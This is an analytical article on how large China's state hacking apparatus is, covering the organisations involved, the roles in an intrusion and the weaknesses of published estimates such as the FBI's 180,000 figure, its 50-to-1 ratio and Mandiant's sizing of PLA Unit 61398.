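# How Large Is China's State Hacking Apparatus? Estimates of Its Staff, Budgets and Reach

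## Who does China's state hacking, and what can be counted

Chinese state hacking means breaking into computer networks for China's government, ruling Communist Party or armed forces. Much of it is cyberespionage, which is copying data for intelligence purposes without the owner's permission. Some of it prepares for cyberattacks, which aim to disrupt or destroy systems. The military, the civilian intelligence service and the national police all take part, and private companies work for them.

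The Chinese government does not publish staff numbers for its state hacking, so outsiders estimate them. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. To judge an estimate, a reader needs to know which organisations it covers, which jobs it includes and whether it measures people at all.

### The organisations

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has kept its main cyber units in the Cyberspace Force since April 2024, when it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, the umbrella body that preceded it. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) reconstructed the new layout from recruitment notices, procurement documents and academic research. Five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases collect and analyse intelligence, each roughly covering one of the PLA's military theatres. A Cyberspace Operations Base handles offensive cyber operations for the whole country, as well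 as electronic warfare, psychological warfare and research. One of its units runs sites with 30-metre dishes for tracking and jamming satellites, and another belongs to an institute that designs computer chips. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists similar duties and adds influence operations. A headcount of the Cyberspace Force would therefore include people who don't hack, and Costello concedes that specific numbers are hard to find.

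The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, consists of a central ministry in Beijing and a much larger body of provincial and city bureaus. Joske (2023), in *State security departments*, estimates that the provincial agencies together have perhaps ten times as many staff as the central ministry, and notes that they run most of the system's foreign intelligence operations. At the time of writing, nobody had publicly traced a cyberattack to the central ministry, but governments and security companies had traced attacks to state security organs in Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin. "The MSS" can mean either the central ministry or the whole national system, which has about eleven times as many staff if Joske's rough ratio holds.

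How tightly Beijing controls the bureaus is less clear. Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, argues that reforms in 2016–2017 gave the ministry direct control over the bureaus' appointments, budgets and oversight. Chavane (2024), in *A three-beat waltz*, a study for the French security company Sekoia, writes that provincial departments still have wide freedom to run cyber operations and hire companies for them. Both may be right, since Schwarck's evidence is mostly about personnel and money.

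The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, investigates crime, monitors the internet inside China and commissions hacking, often against critics of the government. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Lin (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that the MSS tends towards foreign intelligence and long, quiet access to networks, while MPS activity overlaps more with domestic control and the pursuit of dissidents abroad.

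Contractors are nominally private companies that sell hacking, tools, stolen data or infrastructure to these customers. *The hidden network*, Malachiński's 2024 study for Orange Cyberdefense, finds that they range from publicly traded firms to small businesses that often subcontract for the large ones. Some are front companies that people with ties to the MSS or PLA register to rent servers, recruit staff and hide the state's role. Malachiński counts 13 of these around APT40, one of the names security companies use to track Chinese intruders. The 13 had similar names, and their registrations shared people or addresses. An estimate that adds contractors' staff to MSS staff can count the same people twice.

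Cyber militias are part-time reserve units of civilians, formed by an employer or a university, that the PLA can mobilise. Chavane describes "Militia Information Technology Battalions" that the former Guangzhou Military Region set up inside local technology firms, with members picked for technical and language skills. Militia members have day jobs, some in the same industry that supplies the contractors, so double counting is a risk here too.

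### The jobs in one intrusion

Details from separate cases together suggest a rough sequence that begins with tasking, the assignment of intelligence targets to a unit, bureau or contractor. In the American case against people connected with the contractor i-Soon, prosecutors charged two police officers with giving out some assignments, but in other instances the hackers chose the target and then tried to sell the results to the government (The Korea Times, 2025).

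Someone then has to find out who works at the target organisation, what software it runs and which employee might open a forged email. This work does not require a programmer. Malachiński reports that new graduates do some of it, along with translating stolen documents. One of APT40's front companies recruited English-language graduates who did not know what the company really did.

The next job is finding a way into the target's systems. A vulnerability researcher looks for flaws in software, and a developer writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has had no time to fix. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that can still be used against unpatched systems. Zero-days generally take more skill to find than n-days, which anyone can exploit if they act before defenders install the fix.

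China's services have units that specialise in software vulnerabilities. Costello identifies a PLA research unit that looks for them, breaks encryption and develops ways around security software. The MSS's 13th Bureau operates publicly as a centre that reviews software for the government. Kozy (2022) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that this role lets the bureau see which Chinese researchers are finding valuable flaws and take the best of those flaws for operations. In one case a group working for the MSS in Hainan exploited a serious flaw a month before a Chinese company publicly reported it.

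Infrastructure staff rent or hijack servers and home routers to carry the hackers' traffic, so that the victim cannot easily see where it comes from.

An operator, meaning a person who breaks into the target's network or works inside it, becomes involved only at this point. Even this job can be split between operators from two employers. Kozy describes an intrusion in Europe for which MSS officers paid contractors of unknown origin. The contractors got in with tools associated with the Russian criminal underground, moved from machine to machine, and then turned their access over to the officers.

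Hacking produces a mass of files, mostly in a foreign language. Someone sorts them, linguists translate the useful ones, and analysts write the finished intelligence that the customer reads.

Suppose one person does each of ten jobs: tasking officer, target researcher, vulnerability researcher, exploit developer, infrastructure technician, operator, data processor, linguist, analyst and manager. Only the operator enters the victim's network. Most of the others are support staff, whose work the operator depends on. People who talk about "hackers" may mean only the operator or all ten, and they rarely say which.

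Real teams will not match this ratio. In a small firm, one person may do four of the jobs, while in a large service, dozens of operations may use one developer's tool. Costello points out that the PLA's signals intelligence and electronic warfare departments, its services and its military regions each used to find flaws, build tools and buy infrastructure separately. Putting this work under one base allowed sharing, so the same number of intrusions could then need fewer people.

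### People, money, output and potential

Estimates of the size of this apparatus measure one of four things.

The most familiar measure is headcount, the number of people in a defined category at a given time. Joske found that in 1987 Tibet's party committee asked to set up a state security department with 600 staff. That figure covers the whole department and doesn't show how many of the 600 would do technical work. Dates matter because the organisations change. Schwarck reports that one city bureau in Shaanxi lost nearly 19 percent of its staff in reforms that began in 2000. Job titles can also mislead. In 1999 the deputy chief of Shanghai's state security bureau wrote that 58.7 percent of its officers were specialists or technical personnel, including linguists, and complained that most of them were in posts that did not fit their training.

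Budget figures are less informative than they look. The accounts of one city bureau in Guangxi for 1997–2004 show yearly averages of 40.4 million renminbi for administration, which included salaries, and 1.43 million for operations. Schwarck found that, under the rules that applied until 2000, local government paid for administration and the ministry contributed to operations. The operations budget alone would therefore leave out about 96 percent of the spending, while even the total reveals little about how much spying the money bought and nothing about hacking. Contractors complicate this further, since a bureau that buys an intrusion pays for staff who are not on its payroll.

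Output means intrusions, targets or exploits. It is counted from victims, so the count includes only operations that somebody discovered. Output is also only weakly related to staff numbers. In early 2021 a Chinese group known as Hafnium used zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) cites estimates of at least 30,000 victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide within days. Hafnium did not need a larger workforce for that, because automated use of a good exploit reaches many servers. The openings also let in unaffiliated hackers. According to Kozy, several other Chinese groups were soon using the exploit, some probably before Microsoft had released its fix.

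A tracked group is a cluster of intrusions that a security company has named and attributed to one actor. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, describes these names as labels that researchers use to group entities with similar tactics. A label need not correspond to a single office. Chavane thinks that Chinese tracked groups are probably mixtures of state and private actors, and treats APT41 as an umbrella over several clusters. Multiplying the number of groups by a guessed size for each therefore does not give the size of the workforce.

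Potential is the number of people the state could call on, such as militia members, graduates and employees of security firms. It is the easiest of the four to inflate. Kozy notes that Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services. Read literally, that would put every adult in the potential workforce. A useful estimate has to account for who has the skills, how quickly the state could put them to work and what they would stop doing in the meantime. Malachiński values China's cybersecurity industry at over $22 billion, but much of that industry protects Chinese networks and would still have to in a crisis.

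### One organisation, several true headcounts

An invented example shows how much definitions alone can change a headcount. A Chinese security organisation has 1,000 employees. Of these, 150 are operators who work against foreign networks, 250 support those operators, 400 carry out surveillance inside China, and 200 are administrators who serve the whole organisation.

| Meaning of "hackers" | Who is included | Headcount |
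|---|---|---|
| People who enter foreign networks | Operators | 150 |
| People who work on foreign hacking | Operators and support staff | 400 |
| The same, with their share of administration | Operators, support staff and half the administrators | 500 |
| Everyone with a "cyber" job | Operators, support staff and surveillance staff | 800 |
| Everyone on the payroll | All employees | 1,000 |

The third row counts half the administrators as foreign hacking staff because half of the other 800 employees work on foreign hacking. Every figure in the table is correct, and the largest is more than six times the smallest. If the organisation also hires 100 people through a contractor, none of the five rows includes them.

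Comparisons make the problem worse. Suppose a foreign service has 100 operators and counts only them. The Chinese side outnumbers it by 1.5 to one using the first row's count and by ten to one using the last row's, with no change in what either side can do. The FBI's claim, quoted by Lin, that Chinese hackers outnumber its own cyber personnel by at least fifty to one also depends on who is counted on each side.

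### Why domestic surveillance causes the most confusion

Surveillance staff are the largest group in the invented organisation, and including or excluding them changes the total more than any other choice. The same is probably true of real estimates, because the Chinese state watches its own population on a very large scale and the ministries that do this also hack abroad.

This overlap goes back to the founding of the MSS in 1983. Joske found that police agencies supplied most of the new system's personnel, probably as many as 80 percent of the officers in one province. The domestic role has not diminished since. Joske and Jeon conclude in *Redesigning state security* (2023) that a 2018 reorganisation probably gave the ministry a bureau for countering threats to Communist Party rule. The MPS is primarily a police force, and most police work does not involve foreign networks.

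Some very large figures count people who watch or shape online opinion, work that doesn't involve hacking. *China employs two million microblog monitors state media say*, a 2013 BBC report, cites a Chinese newspaper's figure for "internet opinion analysts" on state and commercial payrolls, who read posts and summarised them for officials. CSET's *A Different Kind of Army* also gives a figure of two million, but for paid commentators who post in the government's favour for propaganda departments and internet regulators. Readers could easily mistake the two groups for the same people, or add them together and get four million. An estimate of Chinese "cyber forces" that mistakenly included just one percent of either group would be 20,000 people too high.

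Leaving out everyone with a domestic role would not solve the problem, because some targets are both domestic and foreign. Chavane lists Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, democracy advocates and Taiwan as subjects on which it is unclear how the MSS and the MPS divide cyber work. A police technician who breaks into the email of a Uyghur activist in Germany is an operator by any definition, even though the technician's department is responsible for order at home. An estimate that excludes the MPS would miss that technician, but counting the whole ministry would include traffic police.

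## Officials' headcounts, from 180,000 cyberspies to fifty to one

Two of the best-known figures for China's hackers come from the FBI. An anonymous FBI analyst gave a reporter a total of 180,000 in 2010, and the bureau's director gave Congress a ratio of at least 50 to 1 in 2023 and again in 2024. A separate figure, 50,000 to 100,000, originally described the membership of one private hackers' coalition, but Wikipedia presented it as the size of a national army.

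### The 180,000 cyberspies

The 180,000 total comes from *China's Secret Cyberterrorism*, which the investigative reporter Gerald Posner wrote for The Daily Beast in January 2010, just after Google announced that intruders from China had attacked its network. His source was a senior FBI analyst who knew the contents of a classified FBI report but was not authorized to discuss it. According to the article, the Chinese army had since 2003 developed a network of more than 30,000 military "cyberspies" and more than 150,000 "private-sector computer experts" to steal American military and technological secrets.

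Posner does not explain how the FBI counted them. His account relies on one analyst's description of a secret document, so readers cannot check it against the original evidence.

The private-sector experts make up five-sixths of the total, and their connection to the army is unclear. They could be contractors' employees, militia members, volunteers, or skilled people at companies that the army thought it could call on. If one in ten of them did any hacking for the state, the total would be 45,000, and the other 135,000 would only be potential hackers. The figure of 30,000 military cyberspies is a little less vague, but "cyberspies" could mean everyone in a signals intelligence organisation, including linguists and technicians, or only the people who break into networks.

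The FBI report also listed 44,000 attacks from China on Defense Department computers in 2007, 55,000 in 2008 and more than 90,000 in 2009. The 2009 figure works out to about one attack for every two cyberspies, which would be strangely low if their main target was the American military. These counts can't be used to test the headcount, though, because the article doesn't define an attack. It must mean something rarer than a probe, since the article describes a Chinese scanning program that probed American networks thousands of times a minute, and even 1,000 probes a minute would add up to 90,000 in an hour and a half.

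Other details in the article also seem doubtful. The analyst told Posner that the army's hackers made no keystroke errors and left no digital fingerprints, which is hard to reconcile with the same report counting their attacks and tracing them to China. Posner also writes that the Ministry of Public Security had thousands of "Information Warfare Militia Units" watching domestic internet traffic, but the cyber militias that Chavane describes belonged to the military, not the police.

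The analyst did not publicly ask for money. The FBI report recommended that the government openly name China as an intelligence risk, and the analyst thought companies such as Google were underestimating the danger. China's embassy denied that any such programme existed. The 180,000 figure is reasonable evidence that somebody in the FBI was using a number of that size by early 2010, but it is weak evidence of how many people China employed then and no evidence of how many it employs now.

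### How a hackers' coalition became an army

In March 2010 an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy argued that Western reporters concentrated on the Chinese government and overlooked freelancers. China Digital Times, a website that follows the Chinese internet, reproduced its passage on SharpWinner, a hacker who led a coalition with "anywhere from 50,000 to 100,000 civilian members" and took part in international hacking disputes, including one in 2001 that reached the White House.

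The magazine portrayed China's hacking world as loose and chaotic. It cited a report by Damballa, an Atlanta security firm, which concluded that the attack on Google looked like the work of amateurs with unsophisticated tools. It also cited a Financial Times story that a freelancer had written the code. It criticised accounts that implied China had "some centrally administered cyberbureau" full of professional hackers.

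Wikipedia later presented the same range as Foreign Policy's estimate of China's "hacker army". The range was a loose description of one civilian coalition's membership, not a count of state personnel. The mistake is easy to understand because the magazine's headline was "China's Hacker Army", but the article cast doubt on whether such an army existed.

The range is irrelevant to the size of China's state hacking workforce, and it is uncertain even as a figure for the coalition. SharpWinner disappeared from public view in 2007, so the membership figure was probably at least three years out of date when the article appeared. Joining an online coalition may also require no more than registering, and the passage does not indicate how many members could hack.

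### What Wray told Congress

The 50-to-1 claim compares Chinese hackers with FBI staff, so it depends as much on the size of the FBI's cyber workforce as on China's. In 2022 Bryan Vorndran, who ran the bureau's Cyber Division, told Congress that the FBI had "more than 800 cyber-trained agents" across 56 field offices and more than 350 smaller ones. *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber*, a December 2023 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, quotes this figure and Vorndran's assurance that the FBI could put a cyber-trained agent "on nearly any doorstep in this country within one hour".

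A year later, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, compared the same workforce with China's hackers. He was testifying in April 2023 on the bureau's budget for fiscal year 2024, before the House of Representatives subcommittee that decides its funding. Warminsky, in *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’*, quotes his prepared remarks: "if each one of the FBI's cyber agents and intel analysts focused exclusively" on China, "Chinese hackers would still outnumber FBI Cyber personnel by at least 50 to 1."

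Wray's wording is more careful than most repetitions of it. His ratio compares China's hackers with the FBI's cyber staff as if all of that staff worked only on China, so it doesn't measure how many people the FBI actually had working on China. Most of the staff had other work, including investigations of more than 100 kinds of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

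Semafor, which reported the spoken version, mentioned only the FBI's "cyber agents" in the comparison and left out the analysts. It also reported that the extra money would help to employ 200 more cyber agents, but only 31 of the 192 posts the FBI had requested were for special agents. *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (Wray, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee in May, lists the rest as 8 intelligence analysts and 153 professional staff, and gives the cost of all 192 posts as $63.4 million. Another four posts and $27.2 million would protect the bureau's own networks.

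Wray repeated the ratio to the House Appropriations Committee on 11 April 2024, along with the broader claim that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of all other major nations combined. NTD's *Wray* (2024) quotes his prepared testimony. Falun Gong practitioners founded NTD, and the broadcaster is strongly hostile to the Chinese government. Wray referred to "Chinese hackers" in 2023 but to "the PRC's hackers" (the People's Republic of China's) in 2024.

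The second phrase is narrower than "Chinese hackers", which could include criminals who work only for themselves. Yet the ratio stayed at 50 to 1, so either Wray meant the state's hackers both times or the ratio is too rough for the difference to matter. The FBI would have trouble separating the two categories anyway. Wray conceded in his Senate statement that there is "no bright line" between state and criminal activity, because some criminals sell their services to governments and some government hackers commit crimes on the side.

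### Working backwards from the ratio

Wray did not give a total number of hackers or define who counts as one in either version of his sentence. Readers who know the size of the FBI's cyber staff can multiply it by 50 to get a number.

The government used to publish the size of the FBI's cyber staff. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had initially budgeted for 1,333 full-time cyber positions in fiscal year 2014, including 756 agents. The department's *FY 2018 Budget Request At A Glance* lists 1,651 positions, including 881 agents. By 2022 the department had stopped publishing the total. Its *Keep Our Country Safe* (2022), which sets out the request for fiscal year 2023, lists the extra posts that the FBI wanted for fighting cybercrime but describes the existing ones as classified. So when Wray gave his ratio, the number of Chinese hackers and the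 number of FBI cyber staff were both secret.

| FBI staff included | Year | Number | Hackers implied by 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agents | Fiscal 2014 | 756 | 37,800 |
| All cyber positions | Fiscal 2014 | 1,333 | 66,650 |
| Cyber agents | Fiscal 2018 | 881 | 44,050 |
| All cyber positions | Fiscal 2018 | 1,651 | 82,550 |
| Cyber-trained agents in field offices | 2022 | More than 800 | More than 40,000 |

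Vorndran's figure is the closest in time to Wray's, but the two are hard to compare. Vorndran's leaves out analysts, whom Wray included, and probably agents at headquarters too, which may be why it is no higher than the 2018 figure. "Cyber-trained" describes an agent's skills, so some of the 800 may have worked mainly on non-cyber cases.

Wray was counting agents and intelligence analysts, a group that numbered somewhere between the 881 agents and the 1,651 total positions of 2018. The budget sheet does not break down the other 770 positions, but the number of analysts can be estimated from the FBI's ratio of analysts to agents elsewhere. The 2018 request had about 24 analysts for every 100 agents across the whole FBI, and the 2023 request for new cyber posts had 8 analysts for 31 agents, or about 26 per 100. These ratios give 210 to 230 cyber analysts, for a total of about 1,100 agents and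 analysts. At fifty hackers for each of them, China would have about 55,000.

This is only a rough guess. Cyber work may need more analysts than the FBI's other work does, and the workforce may have grown between 2018 and 2023. The department kept asking for more people, including 137 in its request for 2023, but adding up its requests would not give the number it hired. In the same document, it called the previous year's $40 million request "still essential", which suggests the FBI was asking again for things it had not yet received. The number of positions can also exceed the number of people at work. In fiscal year 2017 the bureau had 35,158 positions but budgeted for the equivalent of only 33,372 full-time staff.

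A range of 1,000 to 2,000 agents and analysts allows for most of these doubts and, at 50 to 1, implies 50,000 to 100,000 hackers. The upper end is less likely because the number of agents and analysts would have had to nearly double in five years. But Wray said "at least" 50 to 1, so each of these totals is a minimum. If the FBI's real estimate was 80 to 1 and he rounded it down to be safe, a base of 1,100 would imply 88,000 hackers.

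By coincidence, Foreign Policy gave the same range, 50,000 to 100,000, for SharpWinner's coalition. A reader who finds the Wikipedia figure and then does this calculation could easily think that two independent sources agree. The two figures describe different people at least 16 years apart, and one was never an estimate of state hackers.

The FBI's 2010 total of 180,000 doesn't fit the ratio of "at least 50" to one well. If that total still held in 2023, Chinese hackers would have outnumbered 1,100 FBI staff by about 164 to 1. "At least 50" would be true, but a surprisingly modest claim to make at a budget hearing. The 30,000 military cyberspies alone would give 27 to 1, which is too low. Either the FBI changed its estimate between 2010 and 2023, or it was counting a different set of people.

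### Support staff on one side of the scale

The phrase "agents and intel analysts" leaves out most of the people the FBI wanted to hire. Of the 192 posts in the 2023 request, 153 were for professional staff, the bureau's term for everyone who is neither an agent nor an analyst. This category includes some of the FBI's technical experts. If Wray's "hackers" included the developers, infrastructure staff and linguists who support China's operators, the ratio included China's support staff but left out many of the FBI's.

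Counting all 1,651 of the FBI's 2018 cyber positions corrects for this, and the same 55,000 hackers would then outnumber them by 33 to 1. Another way to correct for it is to remove support staff from the Chinese side. The invented organisation in the previous section had 250 support staff for every 150 operators. In that proportion, 55,000 people would include about 21,000 operators, who would outnumber the FBI's agents and analysts by 19 to 1.

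Wray's wording is also ambiguous, because it refers first to agents and analysts and then to "FBI Cyber personnel", which could mean everyone in the cyber programme. The second phrase is most likely shorthand for the first, but if it does mean everyone, the ratio implies more than 80,000 hackers.

### What the extra staff would have changed

Wray gave the ratio while asking for 31 more agents and 8 more analysts. If the FBI had 1,100 people in those jobs facing 55,000 hackers, the additions would lower the ratio from 50 to about 48. The size of the FBI's existing staff makes little difference. Starting from the same ratio of 50 to one, the additions would lower it to just under 48 if the FBI had only 800 people in the two jobs, and to 49 if it had 2,000.

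If professional staff count, the new posts would lower the ratio further. Adding all 192 to the 1,651 positions of 2018, with 50 hackers for each of those 1,651, would bring it to about 45 to one. To halve the ratio, the FBI would have to double its cyber workforce. It could not reach one to one even by assigning its entire staff to cyber work. Its full budget request for 2024 covered 37,312 positions, including the people who check fingerprints and run background checks on gun buyers, and 55,000 hackers would outnumber them.

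The FBI may still have needed the staff, since a few dozen agents can investigate many intrusions. But the ratio doesn't justify any particular number of agents, because it would look almost as alarming if Congress approved the request as if it refused.

Congress did not seem persuaded. The Cipher Brief reported that the FBI had wanted $60 million more for cybersecurity than it received in 2023, while the House committee proposed to cut $15 million. When Wray repeated the ratio in 2024, the FBI was requesting less for cyber work. Its *FY 2025 President’s Budget Request* (2024) sought only 12 more cyber positions, 4 of them for agents, and $7 million. Most of the new money it requested was to restore jobs. The bureau expected to lose about 900 headquarters positions because its funding had not kept up with inflation, although its list of affected divisions does not include the Cyber Division.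 By then the ratio supported a general plea against cuts more than a plan to hire people to work on Chinese hacking.

### How far to trust the ratio

There are good reasons to take Wray's figure seriously. The FBI investigates Chinese intrusions in the United States, warns the victims and receives intelligence from other American agencies, so it can see evidence that outside researchers can't. Its director also knows exactly how many cyber staff the bureau has. Wray put the ratio in prepared testimony two years in a row, so he didn't misspeak. And the claim doesn't need to be precise to indicate the rough size of the workforce. The staffing figures in the table imply between about 38,000 and 83,000 hackers, which is a fairly narrow range for a secret workforce in another country. A reader could reasonably conclude that China has tens of thousands of hackers, rather than thousands or hundreds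 of thousands.

That range understates the real uncertainty, though, because it reflects only what outsiders don't know about the FBI. The figure of 50 also depends on an estimate of China's hackers, and Wray gave no indication of how uncertain that estimate was. His statement doesn't show whether an analyst based it on intercepted personnel records or on a chain of guesses. Classified evidence can justify more confidence in a number than the public evidence does, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

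The ratio also compares groups that do different work. FBI agents mostly investigate intrusions, help victims and build criminal cases, while China's hackers break into networks. The ratio can indicate the FBI's workload, but not how China's hacking force compares with those of other countries. The obvious American counterparts are the military and intelligence services that break into foreign networks. Even as a count of defenders, the ratio leaves out the staff of other agencies and thousands of private security teams that protect American networks.

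The two sides of the ratio also cover different targets. Wray imagines every FBI cyber agent and analyst working on China, but he counts all of China's hackers, including those who spend their time on Taiwan, India or dissidents in Europe and may never touch an American network. If half of the 55,000 worked on targets outside the United States, there would be 25 hackers targeting America for each FBI cyber agent or analyst.

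Wray could fairly reply that he was describing the bureau's workload to the people who fund it, to explain why it could not keep up with these intrusions. The ratio makes sense for that purpose, although the number of victims would probably be a better measure, since one hacker can attack many organisations. The ratio is misleading when people quote it as a measure of Chinese and American strength.

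### FBI staffing since 2024

Wray left the FBI in January 2025, but Lin was still quoting the ratio in 2026. The FBI had changed by then, so the ratio may have been out of date even if it was accurate in 2023.

The bureau as a whole has shrunk. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance* shows agent positions falling from 13,445 in fiscal year 2024 to 12,902 in 2026, and analyst positions from 3,157 to 2,880. It does not give the number in the cyber programme. If cyber jobs fell at the same rates, the number of cyber agents and analysts would have dropped from about 1,100 to about 1,045, and the ratio of Chinese hackers to the bureau's cyber staff would have risen from 50 to 1 to roughly 53 to 1 without China hiring anyone. The 2027 request would reverse the overall decline and add 152 cyber positions, 37 of them for agents, compared with 686 for fighting violent crime.

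The FBI has also shifted staff time to other work. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, an immigration policy analyst, told The Intercept (2026) that 6,500 FBI personnel were spending at least an hour a day on immigration in September 2025. That is almost one-fifth of the bureau's positions that year, but an hour a day is a low threshold, and the figure does not show how many normally did cyber work. A headcount ratio like this one still counts a cyber agent who spends half the week on immigration raids as a full cyber agent.

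The FBI announced its first public cyber strategy on 9 September 2026 (Combs, 2026, *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals*). According to The Record, the Cyber Division has separate teams for China, Russia, criminal gangs and other threats, and each will develop its own classified strategy. Wray's comparison supposed that all the FBI's cyber agents and analysts worked on China, whereas the size of the China team would allow a comparison with those who actually do. If the team had a quarter of the 1,100 agents and analysts, the 55,000 hackers would outnumber it by 200 to 1.

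## Sizing units from buildings, tenders and job notices

The evidence behind the FBI's ratio is secret, but even a secret unit leaves some public evidence. It needs offices, cables and new graduates, and the companies and universities that supply them keep records. Analysts who find these records can often describe a unit in detail, but working out how many people it employs is much harder.

### From a cover number to a headcount

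Researchers usually start with the five-digit cover designator that the PLA gives each unit, which appears on uniforms, outside barracks and in official publications in place of the unit's real name. The best-known example is Unit 61398, the subject of *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant. The company searched Chinese government websites for pages that gave both the number and the real name, the Second Bureau of the General Staff's Third Department, and found none. It found the connection in less guarded sources, including an internal memo from the state-owned company China Telecom that put the real name in brackets after the number.

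The next step is to find the premises. Mandiant used phone directories to find several addresses for the unit on Datong Road in Shanghai's Pudong district. A contract notice named the company that put up a new building there, and satellite photographs from 2006 and 2008 showed the site before and after construction.

Other records indicate what the staff do. Academic papers list their authors' employers, and people from Unit 61398 had published on network security and on hiding messages in Word documents. Costello used patent filings to connect a cyber research unit with a compound in Beijing. *Occupying the Information High Ground* (Krekel, Adams and Bakos, 2012), a study for a US congressional commission, describes a customs official whose online profile mentioned an earlier job as a Russian translator at a PLA technical reconnaissance bureau.

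The last step converts a count into an estimate of staff, which always requires an assumption. Analysts can divide floor space by the space each person uses, or the number of servers by how many one technician can look after. Vacancies require a guess about turnover. If a unit advertises 40 jobs a year, all to replace people who leave, it has about 800 staff if 5 percent leave annually and about 400 if 10 percent do. If half of the jobs are new posts, both estimates fall by half.

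### The building on Datong Road

Mandiant had been tracking a group it called APT1, which had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006, mostly in English-speaking countries. The company concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398, partly because the hackers' connections led back to the part of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters.

The unit's central building has 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet (about 12,100 square metres) of floor space. Mandiant estimated that it had offices for about 2,000 people, and that the whole unit had "hundreds, and perhaps thousands" of people. It separately estimated that the operators alone numbered "at least dozens, but potentially hundreds", based on the size of their server network.

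Mandiant's range for the whole unit does not follow from the size of the one building. Mandiant noted that the unit had several buildings, some even larger. If one held 2,000 people, the whole unit should have had well over 2,000, not "hundreds". Mandiant probably included the lower figure because it did not know who actually worked there. The unit also used some of its space for a clinic, a kindergarten and guesthouses.

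In May 2014 the US Department of Justice announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, alleging that three had hacked or tried to hack American organisations and two had managed infrastructure such as domain accounts. The charges supported Mandiant's claim that the unit hacked foreign companies, but they did not test its estimate of the unit's size. They also do not suggest that three-fifths of the staff were hackers, because investigators can identify people who leave traces on a victim's network or on the servers used to attack it, and a linguist who translates the stolen files leaves none.

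Prosecutors placed the work of the five charged officers near 208 Datong Road, the address of the central building that Mandiant measured. Stokes (2015), in *The PLA General Staff Department Third Department Second Bureau*, notes that the men belonged to the bureau's Third Office, which he places in Baoshan, a district about 20 kilometres to the west. The Third Office used a different cover number, 61800. Stokes could not confirm its exact location, but if he has the right district, the officers probably did not work in the central building.

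Stokes found that the headquarters compound housed the bureau's leaders, its administrative departments and a few offices. Altogether the bureau had at least 12 offices and work stations, including probable radio interception sites as far away as Heilongjiang, in the north-east. Even an accurate headcount of the Datong Road building would therefore include many people who did not hack and miss some hackers who worked elsewhere.

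### What the floor space implies

Mandiant's figure of 2,000 people allows about 65 square feet per person, or roughly two metres by three. That is tight if the building's total area includes corridors, stairs and machine rooms, and Mandiant does not explain why it chose that density. The table also uses three larger allowances per person and three possible shares of operators. All of these inputs except Mandiant's 65 square feet are assumptions. The middle share, 15 percent, comes from the invented organisation described earlier.

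| Floor space per person | People in the building | Operators at 5% | Operators at 15% | Operators at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 sq ft (Mandiant) | 2,000 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 sq ft | 1,307 | 65 | 196 | 392 |
| 150 sq ft | 871 | 44 | 131 | 261 |
| 250 sq ft | 523 | 26 | 78 | 157 |

The highest estimate of the number of operators is 23 times the lowest, although nobody disputes the size of the building. All twelve results also fit Mandiant's other estimate, based on servers, of dozens to hundreds of operators, so the floor space adds almost nothing to it. Floor space is more useful for ruling out very high figures. The building could not hold 20,000 office workers, for example.

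The total also depends on how much space computers took up and whether staff worked shifts. If computers filled four of the 12 floors, Mandiant's figure of 2,000 people would fall to about 1,330. Shift work would raise it. Stokes thinks the headquarters probably ran a 24-hour watch centre, and if three people took turns at each of 400 of the 2,000 desks, the building would have 2,800 staff.

### Where the 130,000 came from

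Mandiant also put the estimated staff of the whole Third Department, which was the PLA's main signals intelligence organisation, at 130,000. It took the number from Krekel, Adams and Bakos but left out their warning. They had called 130,000 the "high end figure" among estimates that "vary widely", and added that the exact number "remains unsubstantiated". Their source was a 2011 paper by Ian Easton and Mark Stokes about China's electronic intelligence satellites.

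Figures like this stay in use because there is little to replace them. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, reports that many foreign observers likewise use one institute's estimates of the PLA's overall size because Beijing gives few specifics.

A web page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the Third Department a much lower figure of "approximately 20,000 personnel", preceded by the word "allegedly". The page apparently dates from April 2000, so growth may account for some of the difference.

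The two figures may also cover different organisations. Mandiant's figure of 130,000 covers 12 bureaus, three research institutes and 16 "regional and functional bureaus". Stokes also counts 16 other bureaus, but says they support the military regions, the navy, the air force and the missile force. In his account, the Third Department had direct authority only over the 12 bureaus, the three institutes and a computing centre.

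The size of the Datong Road building is consistent with both figures. Dividing 130,000 people among Mandiant's 31 bodies gives an average of about 4,200 each, while dividing 20,000 among the 12 bureaus and three institutes gives about 1,300. The Second Bureau was one of the largest, and with one building for 2,000 people and several other buildings, it could fit either average.

Most of the 130,000 probably did not hack, though nobody appears to have published a split between signals intelligence and hacking. Krekel and his co-authors describe them as linguists, technicians and researchers. Stokes, Lin and Hsiao (2011) list cyber surveillance among the department's tasks, along with intercepting radio and satellite communications, making and breaking codes, translation, analysis and network security.

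The bureaus' known missions don't provide a ratio either. *China's Military and Satellite Intelligence Programme* (Bhattacharjee, 2018) summarises them from earlier research. The Third Bureau may have collected short-range radio traffic, the Tenth may have tracked missiles and the Twelfth apparently worked on satellites. The paper lists a possible speciality in attacking and defending networks only for the Seventh. But its entry for the Second Bureau, whose officers the United States charged with hacking, mentions only intelligence on the United States and Canada, so other bureaus with a regional target could have had hackers too.

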